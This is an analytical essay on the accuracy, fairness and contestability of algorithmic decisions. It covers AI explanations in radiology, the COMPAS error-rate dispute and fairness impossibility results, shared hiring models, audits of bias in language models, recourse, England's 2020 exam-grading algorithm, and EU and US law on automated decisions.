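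When GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed it about 30 percent of the time, whether they saw brief comments or step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 80 percent of the time. The step-by-step reasoning therefore avoided the overreliance that the list caused, but it didn't help radiologists reject wrong answers any more than brief comments did. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

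People without medical training seem to be at more risk. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Orson Xu and colleagues tested 623 of them and 153 primary care physicians on images of skin conditions. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percent, while an answer with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1 percent. When the AI was right, explanations helped lay people more than bare answers did. The explanations therefore made people follow the AI more without helping them judge when they should.

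The physicians were no more accurate with explanations than with answers alone, but their confidence matched their accuracy better. They could probably check a claim about the edge of a mole against the picture. Most lay people would have to take such a claim on trust.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that written reasoning can be so persuasive partly because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model seem to think. In their view, this isn't enough to make people defer, since other people think too and nobody lets just anyone calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the thinker knows more than they do, and years of headlines about AI beating doctors have encouraged that belief. Many users see only a summary of the reasoning, or a label such as "analysing", which shows them even less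 about how the model got its answer.

Lack and colleagues argue that people should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and some of its evidence is indirect. For example, they note that fewer than 1 percent of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the sources, but many of the rest may not care enough about the answer to check. The skin study supports some caution with lay users. For specialists the advice goes too far, since the radiologists who saw the most reasoning did best and were no more easily misled than those who saw brief comments.

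### Whether an approximate explanation is better than none

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to explanations computed after a model has made its decision. They think these produce "ersatz understanding", in which users wrongly believe they know how the model works. An explanation can also change completely when a few pixels of the image change, and it can confuse people investigating a mistake because it doesn't show what caused the decision. If regulators approved only models that a simple explanation could approximate well, companies might have to give up some of the most accurate ones. They would prefer regulators to ask for clinical trials that show how well a model works when its intended users work with it.

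Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on experts whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. Hatherley and colleagues also think hospitals can reduce the risk of overconfidence, for example by making physicians record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before seeing the AI's.

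The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Babic and colleagues mainly oppose making explanations a condition of approval, while Hatherley and colleagues argue only that explanations can be useful. A hospital could agree with both, and keep heat maps if its own radiologists make fewer mistakes with them. But the comparison with human experts is too generous, because a physician can ask a colleague a follow-up question and can't ask a heat map one. An explanation that fits a model on 90 percent of cases may also fail on the unusual ones, where the physician often most needs help.

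A readable model avoids this problem. Babic and colleagues recommend one for decisions such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients have a claim to know the rules. Babic and Cohen (2023) argue that institutions should face that loss of accuracy openly instead of covering it up with explanations of an opaque model.

Some bioethicists argue, against London, that a less accurate model that physicians can understand can be better for patients' health. Physicians may ignore a model they can't understand, or misjudge when to overrule it, so always preferring the more accurate model could also lead to deaths.

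Whether it does depends on how much better physicians use the readable model. In the earlier example, a person who was right 80 percent of the time overruled a more accurate model in a random half of their disagreements and made 85 correct decisions in 100. Suppose the person instead uses a readable model that is right only 86 percent of the time, and that their errors are again independent. The person will make more than 85 correct decisions if they pick the right answer in more than 57 percent of disagreements, which doesn't seem difficult.

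But Bell and colleagues' participants understood readable models no better than opaque ones, so a hospital can't assume that its physicians would reach 57 percent. If the hospital let the opaque model decide, 90 decisions would be correct, and physicians using the readable model would have to be right in about 75 percent of disagreements to match that. The argument for the less accurate model is therefore strongest where a physician has to make the final decision.

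## Fairness and who bears the model's errors

A model can be more accurate than people overall and still be less accurate for some of the people it judges. Suppose human decision-makers are right 80 percent of the time for everyone, while a model is right 92 percent of the time for a majority group that makes up 90 percent of the population and 70 percent of the time for everyone else. Among 1,000 people, the model would make 102 errors where humans would make 200, but errors affecting the 100 people outside the majority would rise from 20 to 30.

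| | People | Human errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 180 | 72 |
| Minority | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 102 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80 to 89.8 percent, but accuracy for the minority falls by ten points. These figures give members of the minority no reason to accept the model. People who believe in following the more accurate source should agree with them, because humans are more accurate for this group.

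The institution could use the model for the majority and keep human decision-makers for the minority. It would then be right about 908 people, ten more than with the model alone, and nobody would be worse off than before. But it would have to sort people by group, which the law may forbid if the groups are racial. Alternatively, it could wait until the developer improves the model for the minority.

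A model can be less accurate for one group than for another and still be more accurate for both than human decision-makers. If the model were right 85 percent of the time for the minority, it would still make more errors for them than for the majority, but fewer than the humans did. Rejecting it would close the gap only by exposing everyone to more errors. The minority would then have good reason to accept the model and to keep complaining about the gap.

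Models often do worse for minorities because the past records they learn from include fewer people from those groups. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) warns that tools for predicting reoffending, developed mainly on white people, may not work as well for other groups. Models can also do worse for people from underrepresented places. Creel and Hellman note in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that medical systems based on deep learning have drawn disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York. Ordinary testing can miss a model's poor performance for a minority. If a hospital tests a model on 1,000 people and only 100 belong to the minority, a measured accuracy of 70 percent for that group has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

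### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, which scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police had arrested them for a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as higher risk. The table is based on its counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

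| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not rearrested, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| Overall accuracy | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as similar white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe (now equivant), which made COMPAS, answered that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Its summary, *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also found no evidence in the same data that the scores predicted reoffending differently by race.

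Both sides described the data correctly, but they were answering different questions. A judge who sees a higher-risk rating wants to know how often people with that rating reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being rated higher-risk anyway.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both of them when the groups have different base rates. The proof rests on one equation:

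FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who will not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who will reoffend whom the tool misses.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, half will reoffend. The tool catches 70 percent of those 500, which is 350 correct flags. Correct flags are 70 percent of all flags, so the tool flags 500 people, 150 of them wrongly. Those 150 come from the 500 who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 30 percent.

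In the other group, only 20 percent, or 200 people, will reoffend. The tool flags 200 people, of whom 140 will reoffend and 60 will not. Since 800 people in this group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 7.5 percent. The tool works equally well for both groups by Northpointe's measure, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

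By the same calculation, the difference in rearrest rates explains most of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both races, equal to its overall figures of 61 and 37 percent, its false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white ones.

A more accurate tool reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the tool in the example improved to a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would fall to 5 and 1.25 percent. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but one group's rate would still be four times the other's. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

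A court could equalise the false positive rates for Black and white defendants, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Chouldechova calculates that if a higher-risk rating had to stay equally reliable for both groups, COMPAS would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28 percent. The court could instead set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but then a score of 5 might count as low risk for a Black defendant and higher risk for a white one, which many people would also call unfair.

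All of these figures count arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Suppose 40 percent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would be 30 and 20 percent. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would make the first group look more dangerous, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

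Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error in the dataset raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error lowers the share of higher-risk ratings that were right, but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

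Some philosophers deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, where he examines 11 proposed statistical criteria and rejects all but one as requirements of fairness.

Hedden imagines that everyone gets a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The coins are weighted, and each is correctly labeled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in. Suppose the coins then land heads as often as their labels imply.

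| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm makes twice as many errors in Room B, even though the base rates are equal, because the coins' odds there are closer to even and so harder to predict. It fails both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's, yet it has not treated anyone unfairly because of their room. The only test it passes is calibration within groups, which requires the scores to be calibrated for each group separately. Hedden accepts that failing the other tests can be evidence of unfairness, but denies that it is proof.

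In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that predictions about people are troubling because a defendant's score comes from what other defendants did, whereas each coin's label in the example describes only that coin. They think scoring people by what others did needs a justification, which might include keeping the harm from errors in proportion between groups.

Their reply shows that the coin example does not settle every case, but they do not answer Hedden's second example. In it, an algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as reoffending, instead of coin flips. It can use any features, as long as its scores are correct on average. If people are still assigned to rooms at random, the algorithm can again make more errors in one room without wronging anyone for being there. So predicting from other people's records does not by itself make unequal errors unfair.

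A more damaging objection is that people are born into racial groups but not into rooms. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and affects the facts used in a prediction. A group that has already suffered from over-policing has a stronger complaint about wrongful detention than the people in Room B have about wrong guesses. But that complaint depends on history and on what happens to the people flagged, and error rates don't measure either.

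A calibrated score does not necessarily "mean the same thing" for everyone, though people often say it does. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and only a perfect model is calibrated for all of them. In ProPublica's data, 61.2 percent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of the women did. A judge who knew that the scores were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants could still badly overestimate the risk from a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also doubts that fairness requires calibration, since people do not usually think that a hiring process without it must be unfairly biased.

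These arguments are about predictions, but the harm from an error also depends on what a court does with the prediction. Chouldechova shows that if a high score leads to a harsher penalty, the group with the higher base rate will generally receive harsher penalties on average, even among people who never reoffend. If a high score instead leads to a place on a drug treatment programme, a false positive may do little harm and could even help.

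### Accurate about the wrong thing

When a high score brings help, people whose scores are too low have the most to lose. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and help from specialist nurses. The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

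The model predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had about 26 percent more chronic conditions. The health system had been spending about $1,800 a year less on each Black patient than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Because the model's scores were based on predicted costs, this lower spending made Black patients appear healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

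A comparison might have shown that this model predicted costs more accurately than people did and was well calibrated by race, but the model would still have sent help to the wrong people. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the disparity in chronic conditions fell by 84 percent.

An accurate model can also pass on an earlier injustice. In an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), the legal scholar Ben Eidelson describes concerns that grow stronger as algorithms become more accurate, because they arise when merit itself is unjustly distributed. For example, a university might want to admit the applicants who will get the best first-year marks in engineering. Pupils whose schools taught no calculus will get lower marks on average, and a more accurate model will reject them more consistently.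 Making the model less accurate wouldn't help them much, but the university could teach them calculus or select for something other than first-year marks.

### Being judged by other people's records

Some people object to statistical prediction even when it is accurate and treats groups alike. A careful young driver, for example, pays more for insurance because other young drivers crash. Viganò and colleagues compare setting the price from the driver's own record alone with setting it from the records of similar people. They argue that the second method conflicts with a duty to treat people as individuals, since it charges the driver for other people's behaviour. They think this duty can give way when information about the individual is scarce, or when a prediction prevents serious harm.

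The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gives the standard reply, which is that people also generalise when they judge individual cases. A judge who releases a defendant because the defendant has a steady job is relying on how other employed defendants behaved. A physician who says that a lump "feels benign" is comparing it with lumps in other patients. The judge and the physician may not notice that they are generalising, and their samples are smaller and less carefully recorded than a model's.

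Viganò and colleagues answer that people can generalise from one person's own past, as when someone expects a friend who is always late to be late again. They can, but this method works for few of the decisions in dispute. It can't be used to estimate a patient's chance of dying of cancer, because death happens only once. Even when a driver has had two accidents, we can predict little from them without knowing what happened to other drivers who had two accidents.

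The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. On that view, a model that uses 200 facts about a loan applicant may treat her more individually than a bank manager who notices her age and clothes. A decision-maker also fails to treat someone as an individual if he ignores a decisive fact about her, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, because the model had no place to enter it.

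Eidelson's version is harder for a model to satisfy. It requires decision-makers to give weight to how people have shaped their own lives through their choices. A bank that marks an applicant down for her neighbours' debts fails to do this, however well those debts predict her own. The bank could remove such facts from the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is small, the applicant has a good case for requiring the bank to leave them out.

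### When everyone uses the same model

An error also does more harm if the same person faces it everywhere. Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 percent of them, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject a given applicant is about one in ten million (0.2^10), so almost certainly none of the 1,000 is rejected by every employer.

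Now suppose all ten employers buy the same model, which wrongly rejects only 10 percent of applicants. Wrong rejections across the 10,000 applications fall from about 2,000 to 1,000, but the same 100 people receive all of them and have no other employer left to apply to.

Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary hiring rule needs a justification when a whole industry adopts it, because it then closes off a large part of the rejected applicants' lives. They think a single employer who uses a silly rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, does not usually wrong the applicants it turns away, because they can go elsewhere. They report that over a third of the hundred largest US companies used the same automated screener, HireVue. The usual fairness tests would not detect the problem, since a model can have equal error rates for every race and still reject the same people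 at every company that uses it.

Buying from different companies may not help if the models learned from the same data. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

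The example exaggerates how independently human recruiters judge applicants. If 5 percent of the good applicants have an accent that every recruiter dislikes, recruiters will shut out at least 50 of the 1,000 even without a model.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make the more basic objection that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a model changes who goes without work but not how many people do. Once the first employer hires its top-ranked applicant, the next moves down the same list, so an applicant rejected by one may be hired by another. The example of ten employers assumes that each hires everyone it approves, so there are more jobs when the employers judge separately.

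This is a good answer for jobs, but not for every kind of decision. The number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so when a model misses a patient's tumour, nobody else gains from the mistake. If two hospitals use the same model, a second opinion from the other hospital is also of little use. Loans fall in between, since banks can often lend to more people if more qualify.

Even with jobs, it matters who is left without one. Hedden and Raghavan discuss Creel's argument that people excluded everywhere could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion instead of moving it to others. Creel would prefer employers to add some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance, because applicants are not equally deserving and the jobs should perhaps go to the best. But the 100 people in the example are well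 qualified, and the model is wrong about them. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that separate models can leave the same person unemployed year after year, for instance if every employer ranks that person second. This can happen, so a shared model is not necessarily worse in this respect.

One worry is that employers who share a model lose useful information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can be better off using a shared, more accurate algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, the two people they hire can be worse on average than if each firm had used its own, less accurate method, because a separate ranking gives the second firm a chance to spot someone the first ranking underrated.

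The size of this loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that in a related model of hiring, a shared algorithm poses no grave risk to overall welfare. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can do much better if they account for their rivals seeing the same scores, instead of all interviewing the same top applicants. Hedden and Raghavan suggest averaging many different algorithms into one, which would keep most of the information, though they are unsure whether companies could do this in practice.

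### How an accurate model can reduce unfairness

In the example of 1,000 people, the human decision-makers were equally accurate for everyone, an assumption that favors them. If they were instead right 82 percent of the time for the majority and 62 percent for the minority, their overall accuracy would still be 80 percent. But the same model, at 92 and 70 percent, would then make eight more correct decisions than they did for every 100 people in the minority. Whether the minority should welcome the model therefore depends as much on how accurate the human decisions about them were as on how accurate the model is.

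Human decisions can also be unfair. In a 2022 study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. About a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the gap in replies. A real applicant rejected this way could not have known whether their name was the reason, and in many cases the recruiter could not have known either.

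Such a bias is much easier to find in a model, because a researcher can change the name on an application and run the model again. Hedden and Raghavan add that when many employers share one model, there is only one ranking to inspect. The developer can then correct it for everyone, as the manufacturer of the health model did. In the New York bail study, most of the model's benefit did not depend on widening the racial gap. Critics of COMPAS often cite Chouldechova's equation, but she ends by defending data-driven tools because they tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. She defends them on the condition that developers can show they are free of harmful bias.

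A model can sometimes correct an injustice built into human experts' methods. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. Radiologists' standard grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. The X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the standard grading system missed. Those grades help decide who gets surgery, and a model trained to copy them would have repeated the error.

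Recent audits of language models show less consistent results. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Kline and colleagues found a racial gap of about the same size among human employers, although the two studies measured different things.

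Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that a model's bias also depends on the setting. In their 2025 tests, simple instructions not to discriminate worked until the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a demand to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit that used a different prompt. Editing the models' internal workings, which isn't possible with a human recruiter, reduced the bias to below 2.5 percent in every case.

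Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate. A model could make these mistakes and still do well on a test of diagnosis, because the test would not score the care it recommended.

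Companies have replaced most of the models in these audits, so the figures may not describe current ones. An employer could still use the method to compare its own recruiters with its model, by giving both the same CVs with different names. Minority applicants would then learn how each treats people like them, which they can't learn from the model's overall accuracy or from an audit of the model alone.

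## Challenging a decision and changing its outcome

A model that treats every group fairly will still be wrong about some people, and its low error rate doesn't help them. Suppose a benefits office makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and corrects 60 of them on appeal, leaving 40 people with a wrong decision. If the office then adopts a model that makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and closes its appeals desk because the model is more accurate, 50 people will be left with a wrong decision.

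The model's accuracy should affect how the office treats complaints. If the model is rarely wrong, a claimant who says only "this is a mistake" is less likely to be right than before. But a claimant who can show that the office confused her with someone else has evidence about her own case, and a low error rate doesn't refute that evidence.

To make such a challenge, she needs to know what data the office used. She also needs an objection of a kind that the office will accept as a reason to change its decision. The reviewer must be able to overrule the model, because running it again on the same data will usually give the same answer. The review must also finish while a different answer can still help her.

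Buijsman cites Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm's list of what people should be able to contest: the data, possible bias, the system's performance, and its role in the decision. Most of this requires only disclosure, but disputing an opaque model's reasoning is harder. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer propose letting people suggest a different rule, which the institution must show to be worse than its own. A loan applicant might suggest that missed payments more than three years old shouldn't count. Buijsman objects that nobody knows where an opaque model's current cutoff is, and that the fact that another system would have given a favorable decision is no argument for switching to it. The bank could partly answer the first objection by changing the dates of the missed payments in the applicant's file and running the model again.

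### The cheapest change that flips the decision

Recourse concerns what a person can do next, even if the decision was correct. To find this out without examining the model's workings, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest searching for the case most like the person's that gets a different output. A bank can then tell a loan applicant, "You would have got the loan if your income had been $40,000." Wachter and her colleagues want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or change a future one. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, and who has never missed one, has found an error.

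The nearest case may be one that the applicant can't reach, such as being ten years younger. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), by Berk Ustun and colleagues, therefore restricts the search to changes that a person could make:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

- x is the list of facts about the person.
- a is a set of changes to those facts.
- f is the model, which approves or refuses.
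- A(x) is the set of changes open to this person.
- cost(a) is how hard the changes are to make.

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 2 points for each $10,000 of income, subtracts 3 for each missed payment, and approves anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has one missed payment scores 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3. If she earned $10,000 more, she would score 8 − 3 = 5. If she cleared the missed payment, she would score 6 − 0 = 6. Either change gets her the loan, and the easier one is her recourse. Clearing the payment looks easier if the debt is $400, but the bank can't be sure, because she may have just been offered a better-paid job.

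### What goes wrong with recourse

A missed payment can stay on an American credit report for seven years even after the borrower has paid. If the bank counts it for that long, the applicant can't clear it and has to earn more or wait.

Some people have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues prove this with a small example that can be adapted into a loan rule. The rule gives applicants one point each for having a job, having savings and being up to date with their bills, subtracts two for a past bankruptcy, and approves anyone with three points. Someone who was once bankrupt can never score more than one. The paper also proves that a linear model always gives a person recourse if they can raise or lower, without limit, some fact that counts in the score. But the change required may be unrealistic. In the bank's rule, that fact is income, and an applicant with five missed payments would need to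 earn $100,000.

Changing one fact about an applicant can also change another. If the bank gave points for years in the same job, the applicant who moved to a better-paid job would gain points for income but lose points for job tenure. If she followed advice that treated the two as separate, she could change jobs and be refused again.

Applicants may also game the score, as students might join debating clubs to get a better result from GOV-1. If the bank tells people that income counts, some will get a relative to put them on a payroll for a month, which makes them no more likely to repay. Gunnar König and colleagues proposed in 2023 that recourse should recommend only changes that would make the person more likely to repay as well as more likely to be approved. This is better for the bank and probably for the borrower, who gains little from a loan she can't pay back. But it requires knowing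 what causes people to repay, and a model can predict repayment accurately without anyone knowing that.

The bank may also replace its model before the applicant has finished following its advice. Suppose she takes a year to raise her income to $40,000, and meanwhile the bank retrains the model on newer data, raising the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 4. She now scores 8 − 4 = 4, and the bank refuses her again. The new model may well be more accurate, and the bank may have retrained it for that reason. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a year and accept a few more bad loans as a result.

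### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of COVID-19, including A-levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places. Students would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to the summary of *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, a 2020 report by the exams regulator, Ofqual.

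Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model then took the school's A-level results in that subject from the previous three years and adjusted them if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous students. It assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order. The model didn't use teachers' predicted grades in larger classes, but students in very small classes received those grades because there was too little past data. Private schools had more small classes.

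Suppose 10 percent of a school's history students had got an A in earlier years, 40 percent a B, 40 percent a C and 10 percent a D. If this year's 20 students had earlier results similar to theirs, the top two would get an A, the next eight a B, the next eight a C and the last two a D. The best history student the school had ever taught could not get an A*, the highest grade, because nobody there had got one before.

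The regulator defended the model by arguing that it kept standards steady. Ofqual (2020) told a parliamentary committee that A-level results would rise by about 2 percent on the year before, and that it had chosen the more lenient option where it had a choice. Teachers' predictions would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 percent to about 38 percent. But stable national totals are weak evidence that individual students' grades were accurate, because shuffling all the grades among students at random would have produced the same totals.

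Ofqual had also tested the model on students who sat exams in 2019. In most subjects it gave the exact grade roughly half to two thirds of the time, and it was rarely more than one grade out. The test overstated the model's accuracy, because teachers hadn't ranked students in 2019 and it used the order of their real exam marks instead. But real exams are also less precise than people think. Ofqual's research had found that the chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would give ranged from 96 percent in maths to 52 percent in one English course.

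When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 percent of grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students could not appeal themselves. Their school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative mistake, or if it could show that its past results were a poor guide to that year's students. It could not appeal on the grounds that a particular student deserved a better grade. Ofqual reasoned that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge a student, so nobody could hear such an appeal.

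So the best history student had no grounds for appeal, because the data were right and the model had worked as designed. She was also short of time, since universities were filling their places that week. The government had promised at the last moment that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August but withdrew them within hours.

On 17 August Ofqual abandoned the model's grades. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's grade. Nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate, because nobody sat the exams, but the teachers' grades were almost certainly too generous overall. Ofqual might have kept the model's grades if individual students had had a working way to appeal, although with hundreds of thousands of grades lowered, appeals would have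 needed a great many reviewers.

### The law in Europe

Ofqual maintained that its grades were not automated decisions, because teachers had supplied the rankings and exam board staff were involved. This distinction matters because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

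A company could try to avoid all this by having an employee sign off on each output. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. What counts as drawing strongly is still open to argument. A physician who reads a scan and then looks at a model's flag is probably well outside the rule.

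In February 2025 the same court ruled on what people can find out about an automated decision. An operator had refused an Austrian woman a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach her score, detailed enough for her to contest it. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

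The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop these changes. In late October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed on their position but the European Parliament had not, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

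The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions made by a person with a model's help. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, hiring and exams. Most medical devices count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 usually wouldn't help the patient with the flagged scan. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it is relevant only where the GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't apply.

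Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be of little use yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) didn't change the article's wording, but it postponed the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It also exempts most systems already in use by that date until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The regulation doesn't specify how this affects Article 86. On a natural reading, someone a bank refuses today can't yet rely on the article, and may not be able to in 2028 if the bank keeps its old system.

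### The law in the United States

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that he couldn't check the scores because the formula was a trade secret.

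The court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings, including that the formula was secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Loomis could therefore contest the data but not how the formula used it, and the score's accuracy in his state was unknown. The warnings are accurate, but they don't help a judge decide how much less weight to give the score.

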